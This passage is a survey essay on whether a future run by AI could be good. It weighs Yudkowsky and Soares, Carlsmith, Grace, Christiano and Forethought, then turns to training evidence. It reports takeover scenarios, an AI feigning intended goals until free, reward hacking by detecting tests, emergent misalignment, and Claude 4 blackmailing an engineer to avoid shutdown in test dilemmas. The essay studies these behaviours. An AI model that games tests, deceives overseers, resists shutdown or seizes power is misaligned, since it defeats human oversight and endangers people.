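Even if all these details went well, Alexander would still resist in some cases. To explain why, he imagines that a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens is coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources, and that we discover a clever way to defeat it. He bets that even Page would want to use it. Nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Most arguments for an AI future compare only the civilizations that would exist at the end, but an AI that took the world by force would have violated people's rights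 even if its civilization was splendid.

Alexander concludes that the AIs he would be comfortable ceding the future to "won't appear by default". His essay doesn't prove this, because he doesn't estimate how likely each detail is to go wrong, and he says an outcome between the two stories could be fine. But he breaks the vague hope for a good AI into parts, and an optimist needs a reason to expect each one.

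### Soares on strange minds and empty galaxies

Nate Soares often hears that wanting AI to share our values is parochial. He thinks critics who say this mishear him, as if he wanted AI to like vanilla ice cream because he does. He would count it as a win if the future were full of strange artificial minds having fun in ways he could hardly understand. But he argues that wanting such a future is a value that some minds hold and others lack. An ant queen, for example, doesn't wish us well even if we wish her well.

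The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* adds that an AI that cared nothing for other minds would still have uses for the matter and energy they live on. If it was first in its region of the universe, it could take everything there and prevent any other civilization from ever arising. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "something like a cosmic paradox of tolerance", because anyone who wants a diverse universe has to refuse absolute power to a mind that would make it uniform. The two would even welcome a few such minds in the distant future, with guardrails to stop them from killing their neighbours. So it is consistent to care about alien minds while opposing a handover to the one we are likely to build.

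Soares wrote his puppet-show parable in 2023 for people who expect an AI to have rich and varied goals. In it, an engineer who is turning up the computing power on a text-predicting model says the AI won't be monomaniacal. A colleague replies that humans would look monomaniacal to a being that cared only about titanium cubes, because we would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy people and never spare a galaxy for cubes. All our different civilizations would look about the same to that being. An engineer then argues instead that the AI's values surely won't be simple, and that this is good news for people who value complexity.

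At that moment the AI becomes superintelligent and escapes. It burns every human and every alien child within reach for fuel, and builds galaxies full of vaguely human puppets that dance to satisfy some drives it picked up in training. Nobody is watching, because the AI never had feelings and has long since had itself taken apart. But the shows are highly complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing.

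They are complex in the technical sense that a full description of them would be very long. By that measure, the static on an old television is more complex than a film of the same length, though it is less worth watching. Variety is no better a guide to value, because things can vary endlessly in ways that don't matter to anyone, as with the titanium cubes. An optimist therefore needs to show that a real AI's goals would lead to something worth having, such as conscious beings whose lives go well, and not just to something more interesting than paperclips.

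The parable is much weaker as a prediction. Soares stipulates the AI's drives, its lack of feeling and its sudden rise to power. The supplement's reason for expecting an intolerant AI is that most possible minds don't value other minds, but developers don't pick a mind at random. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, discusses a similar argument, that most of the goals an AI could end up with are incompatible with human survival. It concludes that the argument isn't completely false but doesn't justify the authors' confidence. Christiano has also disputed Soares's pessimism, because he thinks an AI might well keep a little kindness towards weaker creatures.

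Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should build superintelligence someday, after learning far more about how to do it, and they would find it dystopian to freeze the values of the 21st century in place. The human future they defend therefore includes the option of choosing a better AI later, whereas handing the universe to the first superintelligence would probably close off every other option. Waiting would harm farm animals, among others, and it helps only if people use the time well. But human crimes are a poor reason to hurry if the alternative is a more careful handover.

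### Why the imagined AI turns out humane

Critics also explain why people so readily imagine a humane machine. In his essay *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky points out that we predict other people by putting ourselves in their place and using our own brain as a model of theirs, not by working out what their brain cells will do. This works fairly well because human brains are much alike. When we try it on a very different kind of mind, we still predict what a human would do.

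*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, illustrates this with the covers of old pulp magazines, on which bug-eyed monsters carry off beautiful women. The artists presumably had no theory of how giant insects had evolved to be attracted to human women. They found the women attractive and assumed the monsters would too.

Stories make the habit harder to break. Lichfield, Adams and Brooks argue in *The Aliens Are Us* that every story prompts readers to ask what they would do in a character's position, so readers have to judge even aliens by human values. The same is true of robots. R2-D2 is loyal and brave because filmmakers wanted audiences to love him, so his character is no evidence of what a training process would produce.

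People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an AI must work like a stereotypical machine, which Yudkowsky and Soares call *mechanomorphism*. In 1989 Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, and asked whether anyone could picture one writing a novel. Seven years later Deep Blue offered him a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". The computer had no passion for chess and had found the move by searching through enormous numbers of positions. It won their match the following year.

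Deep Blue shows that a machine can do something humanlike for reasons nothing like a human's. A chatbot that gives kind advice may not care about people the way a kind person does, though the advice is hardly evidence that it is callous. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same rule to arguments for their own side, rejecting the idea that AIs would turn on us out of resentment at unpaid work, because resentment is a human emotion too. Their warning is easier to apply to a chess computer than to a model trained on human writing, which might resemble people in more than its behavior.

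### The belief that machines are impartial

Anthropomorphism might explain why people expect an AI to be warm, but those who make the everyday argument also imagine it to be fair. Psychologists have studied a mental shortcut that could explain this, the *machine heuristic*, by which people assume that machines are more accurate, objective or trustworthy than humans.

Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* describes an experiment by S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim. They asked 160 people recruited online to buy a plane ticket from a fake travel agency through a chat agent, either human or machine, which then asked for their credit card details. People who believed strongly in the superiority of machines were more willing to give the details to the machine. For the others, the type of agent made no difference. Sundar warned that the people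 running a machine might be after users' money even if the machine itself isn't.

Marius Claudy and his colleagues found that people can think an AI is more impartial than a human and still prefer the human. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (2022), they asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a human manager chose whom to hire and one where an AI did. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), the average answer was 4.18, a large effect. Yet 76.7% preferred the human. Participants also thought a human was more likely to hire them, and one complained that a machine wouldn't take account of their charm.

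The preference changed once people had a reason to distrust the human. In a follow-up with 369 people on hiring, layoffs, university admissions and loans, 63% chose the human when the human was biased in their favour, but only 19% did when the bias was against them. When they knew the human was biased but not in which direction, 63% chose the AI.

This experiment closely resembles the everyday argument. The researchers described a prejudiced human and a program that ignored race, sex and class, so participants compared a flawed human with an idealized AI. Choosing the AI was sensible given that description. But someone reasoning about actual AI has to ask whether a real hiring program would be that fair, which the participants didn't need to do.

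A low opinion of people may also raise someone's opinion of machines. Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* describes a study in which Maria Molina and Sundar showed 676 Americans a social media post and told them whether an AI, a human or both had flagged it as hate speech or suicidal. Participants who distrusted other people tended to trust the AI more, apparently because they thought of machines as accurate and free from ideology. Experienced users of technology trusted it less because they expected it to miss the nuances of language. Distrust of other people is not evidence of how well an AI moderates posts.

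The machine heuristic is only a partial explanation, and its effects may be fading. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a factual claim from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Overall, the label did not significantly affect how objective or accurate people found the claim. An unplanned analysis found an effect only among those who believed most strongly in the heuristic. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports a study of 291 people in which participants considered AI objective and accurate but thought it lacked human judgment, and the two beliefs cancelled each other out.

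None of these experiments was about governing a country, let alone a galaxy. A survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, which covered 1,103 people in 69 countries, is a little closer. Asked whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, 36.6% agreed, which is a large minority for a form of government that nobody has tried.

Even a perfectly impartial machine might not be good. *Heartless Rulez!* uses the term *mechanical objectivity* for producing results by standard rules, with no personal judgment. Judges and police officers have defended predictive algorithms on similar grounds. But a machine that slaughters chickens is also impartial, since it treats every chicken alike. Impartiality is useful when the rules are good, and part of the complaint about humanity is that many of our rules aren't good.

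The idealized AI combines the warmth of a good person with the fairness of a machine, but has neither human greed nor a machine's indifference. A real system might have the same combination, but it might equally be both greedy and indifferent.

### What the charge defeats

The charge succeeds against both the everyday argument and Page's confidence, since neither rests on evidence about how AI would behave. The psychology adds less to the charge than it may seem to, because a hope that comes from films or from distrust of other people may still come true.

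Other arguments avoid this charge, including Sutton's and Barnett's, which don't assume that AI will be kind. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values through reflection, but only once the AIs are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". The proposal therefore doesn't assume that a good AI will emerge by itself. Teslo's doubt about how anyone could establish that an AI meets these conditions still applies, and companies might not wait for the test results.

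The critics also have a prediction to defend. PepsiCo is a human institution and the puppet shows are fiction, so neither is evidence about training. Showing that training often produces unintended goals wouldn't be enough either. Whether an AI with such goals would leave room for anything else of value depends partly on value fragility, the idea that even slightly wrong values would ruin the future if an AI pursued them hard enough. It also depends on how much power the AI gets, since one that has to share the world with others couldn't fill the galaxy with puppets.

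As cosmopolitans, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to judge the human future by their own standard, which has to cover farm animals. They can reasonably hope that people will treat animals better, but they need to argue for that hope, just as Page needs to argue for his.

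## The opposite charge: ideal humans against a caricature of AI

The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who warn about AI of treating it as an alien "other". They don't want AIs to run the future because AIs would have different values from ours, but our descendants probably will too. On this view, the critics make the reverse of Page's mistake by comparing a paperclip maximizer with a humanity that agrees about what is good and acts on it.

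### How far apart are human values?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), argues that human values cover a range rather than a single point. People disagree, and probably still would after thinking for as long as they liked. Even you might arrive at different values depending on accidents in how your thinking went, so a slightly misaligned AI could have the same values as some version of you. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future it ran should be no worse, on average, than one run by other people.

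Grace allows an exception for people who think a future run on their own values would be vastly better than one run on somebody else's, and who had expected a share of the future that the AI would take from them. But she says these people should worry about more than AI.

Showing that nobody can align an AI perfectly is therefore not enough, because the distance between its values and ours, which Grace calls *d*, might still be small enough. Nobody knows how small it has to be, but Grace thinks *d* might be very small. People also learn many of their values from examples, so an AI's errors might be about as large as the ordinary differences between people, and developers could reduce them with more data. She gives the example that a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a model that has learned from photographs almost never does. Grace suspects that the warnings about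 leaving out one crucial value date from a time when people expected to write human values down by hand.

Grace makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue others. Its real goals could be almost anything, so *d* could be enormous. Her analogy to drawing faces is also incomplete, because drawing a good face only requires knowing what faces look like. As Barnett concedes, an AI could know just as well what people value and not want any of it. Grace is right that pessimists need to say how far an AI's values would be from ours, but her evidence that the distance is small comes mostly from what models know.

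### Human paperclippers

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies to humans the pessimists' argument that value is fragile. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an agent that doesn't mind boredom and replays a single perfect experience forever. Another is people in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Carlsmith has friends who think such futures would be fine. If they would still think so after reflection, they would count as paperclip maximizers under Yudkowsky's argument.

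People who agree about nearly everything can still want opposite things for the universe. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimize suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Selfish people aren't aligned with each other either, since each wants things for themselves.

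Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to start out as a jumble of drives and to go astray as it sorts them out. They argue that reality corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its bad goals. Carlsmith answers that human minds are jumbled too, and that reality doesn't correct our goals either. He grants that humans start closer to one another than to an AI. But nobody has shown that they start close enough to converge, and he calls the hope that they would a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

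Taken to its limit, the pessimists' argument implies that I can't trust anyone else with the future, or even myself tomorrow, because reading a book or falling in love might shift my values a little. This refusal to trust anyone else with power is the "atheism" of Carlsmith's title. He doesn't endorse it, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the future than an AI that fills it with paperclips.

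If small differences in values are ruinous, most human rulers would be ruinous too, and if they are not so ruinous, some misaligned AIs may be tolerable. Pessimists can still argue that AIs' values would differ from ours much more than human values differ from person to person. This may well be true, but it is a claim about training and needs evidence from training.

Carlsmith thinks most of the trouble comes from imagining any single agent with total power. People have never all shared the same values, and they can live together partly because checks and balances stop any of them from becoming a dictator. One reader of the essay compared new AIs to population growth. Every additional person has values of their own and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The reader admitted that the comparison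 would fail if the AIs were warlike or banded together against us. Carlsmith adds that a balance of power among AIs isn't enough by itself, because a world where staple maximizers trade with thumbtack maximizers might have no people in it.

### Being nicer than Clippy

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith notes that the paperclip maximizer, which writers on AI risk often call Clippy, looks a lot like a total utilitarian. With enough power, either might take human bodies apart for the atoms. An agent can therefore want excellent things for the universe and still be deadly to the people around it. People need a powerful neighbour to have what Carlsmith calls niceness, which includes giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it.

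People who fear AI usually worry both that AIs will kill people and take their property, and that AIs will fill the galaxies with things we find worthless. Carlsmith separates these worries by imagining a human sect whose members are kind and obey the law, but spend their spare money on making paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. The imagined sect then grows quickly, works hard and comes to own most of the economy without cheating anybody. Everyone else keeps a secure share that is very large by today's standards, but most of the universe becomes paperclips.

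Carlsmith would call that a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded, and some actions are justified against an invader but not against a competitor. He stresses that he isn't predicting that misaligned AIs would behave like the sect. But the example shows that having different values does not by itself make an AI an enemy.

Carlsmith applies the same test to an old proposal of Yudkowsky's, in which a superintelligence would do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Yudkowsky would include every human, whatever their values, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith thinks that if AIs with moral status already lived among us, fairness might require including them too. If having the wrong values were a reason to exclude them, it would also be a reason to exclude many humans.

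This picture of human ethics may be too kind to humans. Carlsmith writes that "we are nicer than Clippy", and immediately adds that we should be. He needs that qualification because people have often failed to show weaker strangers the tolerance he describes. European colonists, for example, readily found reasons to treat inhabited land as empty.

### Would an AI spare a weaker species?

The most frightening AI in this debate kills everybody because it doesn't care about them either way. Soares explains why it would in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a companion to his puppet-show parable. The AI might burn living things for fuel, as in the parable, or take the sun's energy, which would freeze the Earth. It might also kill people because, having built one superintelligence, they might build a rival. Soares compares us to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and which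 survive mainly because some people like having them around.

Christiano objected, both there and under the parable, that an AI probably wouldn't be completely indifferent. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, not 99%. His main reason was that an AI would give up very little by sparing us. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay its expansion by about a month, and that killing us would gain it only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or even on treating fictional characters well.

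An AI with even a trace of concern for weaker creatures might save us. Christiano thinks humans have more than a trace, and would collectively spend over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has been able to examine, and they turned out to be slightly kind, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind.

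An obvious reply is that every species imagines its own quirks are universal. Christiano thinks this would be a good reply to someone who expected AIs to love art, because only a species that loved art would ask whether AIs would love it too. But any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would be kind. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and to treat them kindly. The counterargument he took most seriously is that evolution shaped our instincts while our ancestors were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, so training might eventually remove kindness if it got in the way of a high score.

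Christiano's 50% estimate was hardly optimistic. He thought four other causes of mass death were each likelier than indifference. AIs fighting each other might seize things that people need to live, and a fairly weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to win. An AI might also want the Earth for data centres, or dislike us.

Soares replied that there are many ways to care about weak creatures, and that most of them would turn out badly for the creatures. An AI might grant people's wishes before they had the wisdom to wish well, or replace humanity with a version it liked better. He suspected that humans would meddle too, for example by teaching a young alien species the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. Christiano answered that normal people ask before they help someone, and try something else if they learn that the recipient doesn't want to be murdered.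 The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep people alive and warp them.

One reader expected an AI's idea of kindness to change beyond recognition as it thought more, much as most people have stopped worrying about what the sky gods want. Another asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty. Christiano agreed that it might, because he was arguing only against indifference. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered that estimate to about 20%.

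These numbers are guesses, but Christiano gives good reasons not to be sure of extinction. The human example is less comforting than he makes it sound. We have a small amount of kindness toward cows and chickens, but we still put them in factory farms, and he acknowledges that people kill cows when it helps them get something else they want. An AI as kind as we are might also exploit us for something it wanted. Christiano thinks that letting AI take over would probably be a mistake even if it didn't kill billions of people.

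### An average person or a dictator

It also matters which humans the AI would replace. They could be average people, a ruler who has seized power, a society that can correct its own mistakes, or humanity after a long period of reflection.

Average people mostly treat their neighbours decently, but most also buy meat. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. Few people who pay for this would hurt an animal themselves. They do the harm at a distance, to animals that cannot object or retaliate. If one person controlled a superintelligence, everyone else might be in the animals' position. Good behaviour among equals also depends partly on incentives. Grace points out that even particularly evil people rarely do anything too objectionable,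 because it wouldn't be in their interests.

Someone who had seized absolute power would no longer face those incentives, but a surprising number of people who read drafts of the Forethought essay thought a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering what was truly valuable and bringing it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill are doubtful. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their views and ask them how to put those views into practice, and a dictator might use a superintelligent adviser in the same way. Great wealth might not make him generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which could earn them $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those potential earnings. Someone who already had everything on Earth might still want more for himself, such as galaxies to collect or more shrines in his honor.

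History is another reason for doubt. Stalin's police shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions. Under Pol Pot, between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people died in less than four years. These are the worst cases, and many autocrats have been merely corrupt or even competent. But scrupulous people are less likely to try to seize power, so those who seize it are not a random sample of humanity.

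Past dictators also depended on soldiers and officials, whereas a ruler with obedient AIs might need far fewer people to cooperate. Those dictators eventually died, and Stalin's successors began emptying the labour camps soon after his death. If the realistic alternative to a misaligned AI were a dictator, the AI would have a much lower standard to meet than if it were replacing a democracy.

### Societies that correct their mistakes

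Societies with elections, courts and a free press have a better record, best known for the abolition of slavery. In the eighteenth century Britain shipped more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than any other country. Campaigners, including formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano, turned the public against the trade. Parliament banned it in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, even though the British were the same flawed people who had profited from slavery.

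Moorhouse and MacAskill draw a less optimistic lesson from abolition. Many other countries gave up slavery because Britain pressed them to, rather than because they discovered that it was wrong. They compare this with the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If power shapes moral views in this way, a German victory in the Second World War might have led most people today to hold much more authoritarian values and think of them as progress. Modern values may also suit modern economies, in which case they might not last once human labour has no economic value.

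Democratic institutions are good at hearing complaints, so they are much safer for people than a dictator would be, but they have also done far less for victims who can't speak up. Groups who suffered discrimination won much of their progress by speaking for themselves, through persuasion, protests and strikes. Chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might not do it either, since a company could design them never to complain and even to enjoy their servitude.

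### Do evolved values deserve trust?

Someone who concedes all this might still want human values to guide the future because they think people at least know what they ought to do. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine a family of arguments against this confidence. Natural selection shaped many of our values, and it favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally right. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody slipped you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true by luck, but it is no longer justified.

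Philosophers have used such debunking arguments against selfishness, the desire for retribution and the preference for our own species. If the argument against species preference succeeded, it would weaken the case for human rule as such, though people who simply don't want to die would still have a good reason to fear an AI takeover. More ambitious versions would debunk all our moral values at once. Dale and Saad consider those less plausible, and say that all these debunking arguments are extremely controversial. But they also think that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They favour a parliamentary approach, in which, roughly, several moral views influence what the AI does.

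The argument would also apply to an AI's values. Training favours whatever scores well, and scoring well has no more obvious connection with moral truth than having many children does. A model that learned its values from human writing would also pick up the ones evolution gave us. If the most ambitious argument were correct, nobody would be justified in saying that the AI's future was better than ours.

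### Humanity after long reflection

The most flattering version of humanity has thought for centuries and corrected all its factual mistakes. Many hopes for a human future depend on this version, but like the idealized AI, it has no track record.

People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought explains this by noting that these things are useful whatever else a person wants. The agreement therefore may not mean that people are close to agreeing about everything that matters. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

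Superintelligent advisers might not help much, because people may not want to hear what they themselves would believe after a million years of thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill liken such advice to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Objective moral truths, if they exist, might be so strange that people would refuse to act on them. If there are none, it is hard to see why different people would end up with exactly the same values.

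How much this matters depends on how easily a future can go wrong. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the series that includes the Forethought essay, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, with no war and very little animal suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even this future might miss most of what was possible, for example because it stays far too small or because its people misunderstand what makes a life go well. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised the estimate to nearly 10%, and now says 5 to 10%.

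The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth a small percentage of the best one could still be wildly better than the world today, and its joys would be entirely real. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think groups with different values could reach a better future by trading, even without universal agreement. People with ordinary tastes could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians took the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Carlsmith's peaceful paperclip makers could presumably join such a trade, but Clippy would have no reason to trade with people it could kill instead.

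MacAskill's low estimate for humans doesn't support letting AI take over, because he counts a takeover by misaligned AI among the outcomes worth roughly nothing. He and Moorhouse do note that a society run by AIs could also reach a near-best future if the AIs found the right moral view and acted on it. MacAskill's 5 to 10% can't be compared directly with Christiano's old guess of 25% for unaligned AIs, because that figure is a share of the best feasible future and Christiano's is roughly a share of what aligned AI would achieve. If aligned AI led to a future worth 8% of the best, Christiano's 25% would put unaligned AI at 2% of the best.

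## What training instils: humane values or proxies for them

Christiano's 25% and MacAskill's 5 to 10% both rest on guesses about what future decision-makers would want. Developers don't write an AI's aims into its code, so nobody can look them up there. The best evidence about what the likely AI would want is therefore what its training rewards and what trained systems do in situations the training didn't cover.

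### What each stage of training rewards

A current AI model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers with random values. In pretraining, it reads the beginning of a document and gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave that word a 50% chance and about 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. Training then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more likely next time.

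Pretraining rewards accurate prediction whatever the text is about, so it rewards a model as much for predicting a torturer's next sentence as a nurse's. But predicting what people write requires a good understanding of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to work out what David wants and whether he would betray a friend to get it.

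Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant. They train it on examples of good replies, which rewards it for resembling them. They also ask people which of two replies is better, train a second model to predict these judgments, and reward the assistant when the second model predicts that people would approve of its reply.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks. The model might try to fix a faulty program while automatic tests check whether it succeeded. A real repair passes the tests, but so might a program that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. The second result is an example of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't want. Companies have greatly expanded this stage, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, warn that older kinds of safety training may not keep up with it.

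These stages all reward behaviour that a caring AI would usually produce, rather than caring itself, and an AI with other motives could produce much of that behaviour too.

### Knowing a value and being moved by it

Pretraining teaches a model what people want, but pessimists doubt that anything in training makes the model care about them. A con artist can likewise know what lonely people long for without caring about them. Part of the reason for this doubt is Yudkowsky and Soares's point that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. A model that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about physics too, so many different tasks push it to improve. But a model can be just as good at chemistry without caring about people.

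Optimists answer that developers decide what training corrects. If half the examples reward decent behaviour, training penalises indecent behaviour as much as bad chemistry. They add that the corrections become finer as training goes on. For example, a model that has learned never to lie will be penalised for telling a murderer where his victim is hiding, and so will learn the exception.

Pessimists reply that an AI with some unrelated goal would score equally well in training if it understood that acting as its trainers want would serve that goal. The AI would need to have the goal and understand its situation before training made it care about the right things, so the order in which it learns these things matters.

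In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who had joined Anthropic by then but was speaking only for himself, contrasts evolution with the training of language models. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, but none of them had the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them want it. It gave them other desires instead, and people with those desires later invented condoms. A language model already has concepts such as honesty and goodness when developers start rewarding it, so training could directly make those concepts its motives.

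But the model also has a concept of what an examiner will approve of, and the reward alone can't determine whether the model becomes honest or merely eager for approval.

What a model has read earlier in training can help determine which values it learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and trained them on artificial documents about a *model spec*, a developer's description of how its AI should behave. They then gave two models identical *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. The models could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had described. Marks and colleagues cite a similar result by Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave better, and that adding descriptions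 of malign AI made it behave worse.

These results support both the optimists' belief that human text can shape an AI's motives and the pessimists' belief that rewarding the right behaviour doesn't determine what those motives will be.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The classic example of a proxy goal comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

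The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had always earned the same points as getting the coin. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was what the designers intended, so a correct reward isn't enough to produce the intended goal.

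More varied training largely solved the problem. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. This fix was easy because the designers knew what to vary. But someone training an AI to be honest may not notice that in all the examples, the honest answer was also the one the rater wanted to hear.

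CoinRun agents also differ from language models in what they represent, and the difference favours the optimists. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that one agent had no internal representation of the coin. If so, it couldn't have wanted the coin, much as our ancestors couldn't have wanted genetic fitness. A model pretrained on human text does represent honesty and kindness, so although the CoinRun experiment shows that training can instil a proxy, it is weak evidence of how often that would happen in a language model.

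### Misconduct that spreads

In work described by Marks and colleagues, Betley and colleagues trained a language model in 2025 to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then began to express desires to harm humans or take over the world, although the coding tasks had no apparent connection to these desires. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

The effect can be large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models that had been narrowly fine-tuned, one each on medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 questions outside its subject eight times, giving 1,344 answers per model. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

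Emergent misalignment is also less regular than one would expect from these figures. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. The models learned their narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90% of their task performance. However, larger models were more prone to misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity, and the AI in this debate would presumably be very large.

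In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct the misaligned models almost immediately. When the researchers evened out superficial features of the data while keeping its meaning, they could again push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. The paper suggests that some reported cases may reflect quirks of the data or the tests. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that a loss of ability can look like misalignment on the usual tests. They compared 8 models across 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways.

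No company would train its main product to write insecure code, but reward hacking could have a similar effect by accident. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the work by Marks and colleagues, mentions that training Claude to cheat at coding led to wider misconduct. A proxy that seems minor in programming could therefore affect how a model behaves elsewhere.

Whether cheating learned in training spreads to other behavior depends on what the cheating seems to mean. Marks and colleagues describe a remedy, *inoculation prompting*, in which developers keep insecure code in the training examples but change the request to ask explicitly for insecure code. The model still learns to write the code, but it doesn't become broadly misaligned. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

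Emergent misalignment complicates the case for both sides. It shows that a model can pick up bad aims that nobody intended, even when the training data barely hint at them. But the aims come from a recognizable human type, the villain, rather than from an alien mind. If a model learns bad traits together, it might learn good ones together too.

### Teaching Claude why

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether good behaviour can spread. They started from a failure found in 2025, when researchers put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and some of the models, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

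The team concluded that later training had mostly failed to cover such cases, rather than accidentally encouraging blackmail. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

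If they are right, the blackmail came from pretraining, and the later training usually prevented it. The human text that optimists rely on to make AI humane also includes stories about hostile AI, such as *The Terminator*.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. When they used new examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

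In another set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of AIs resisting temptation. The advice also improved the model's score more on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%.

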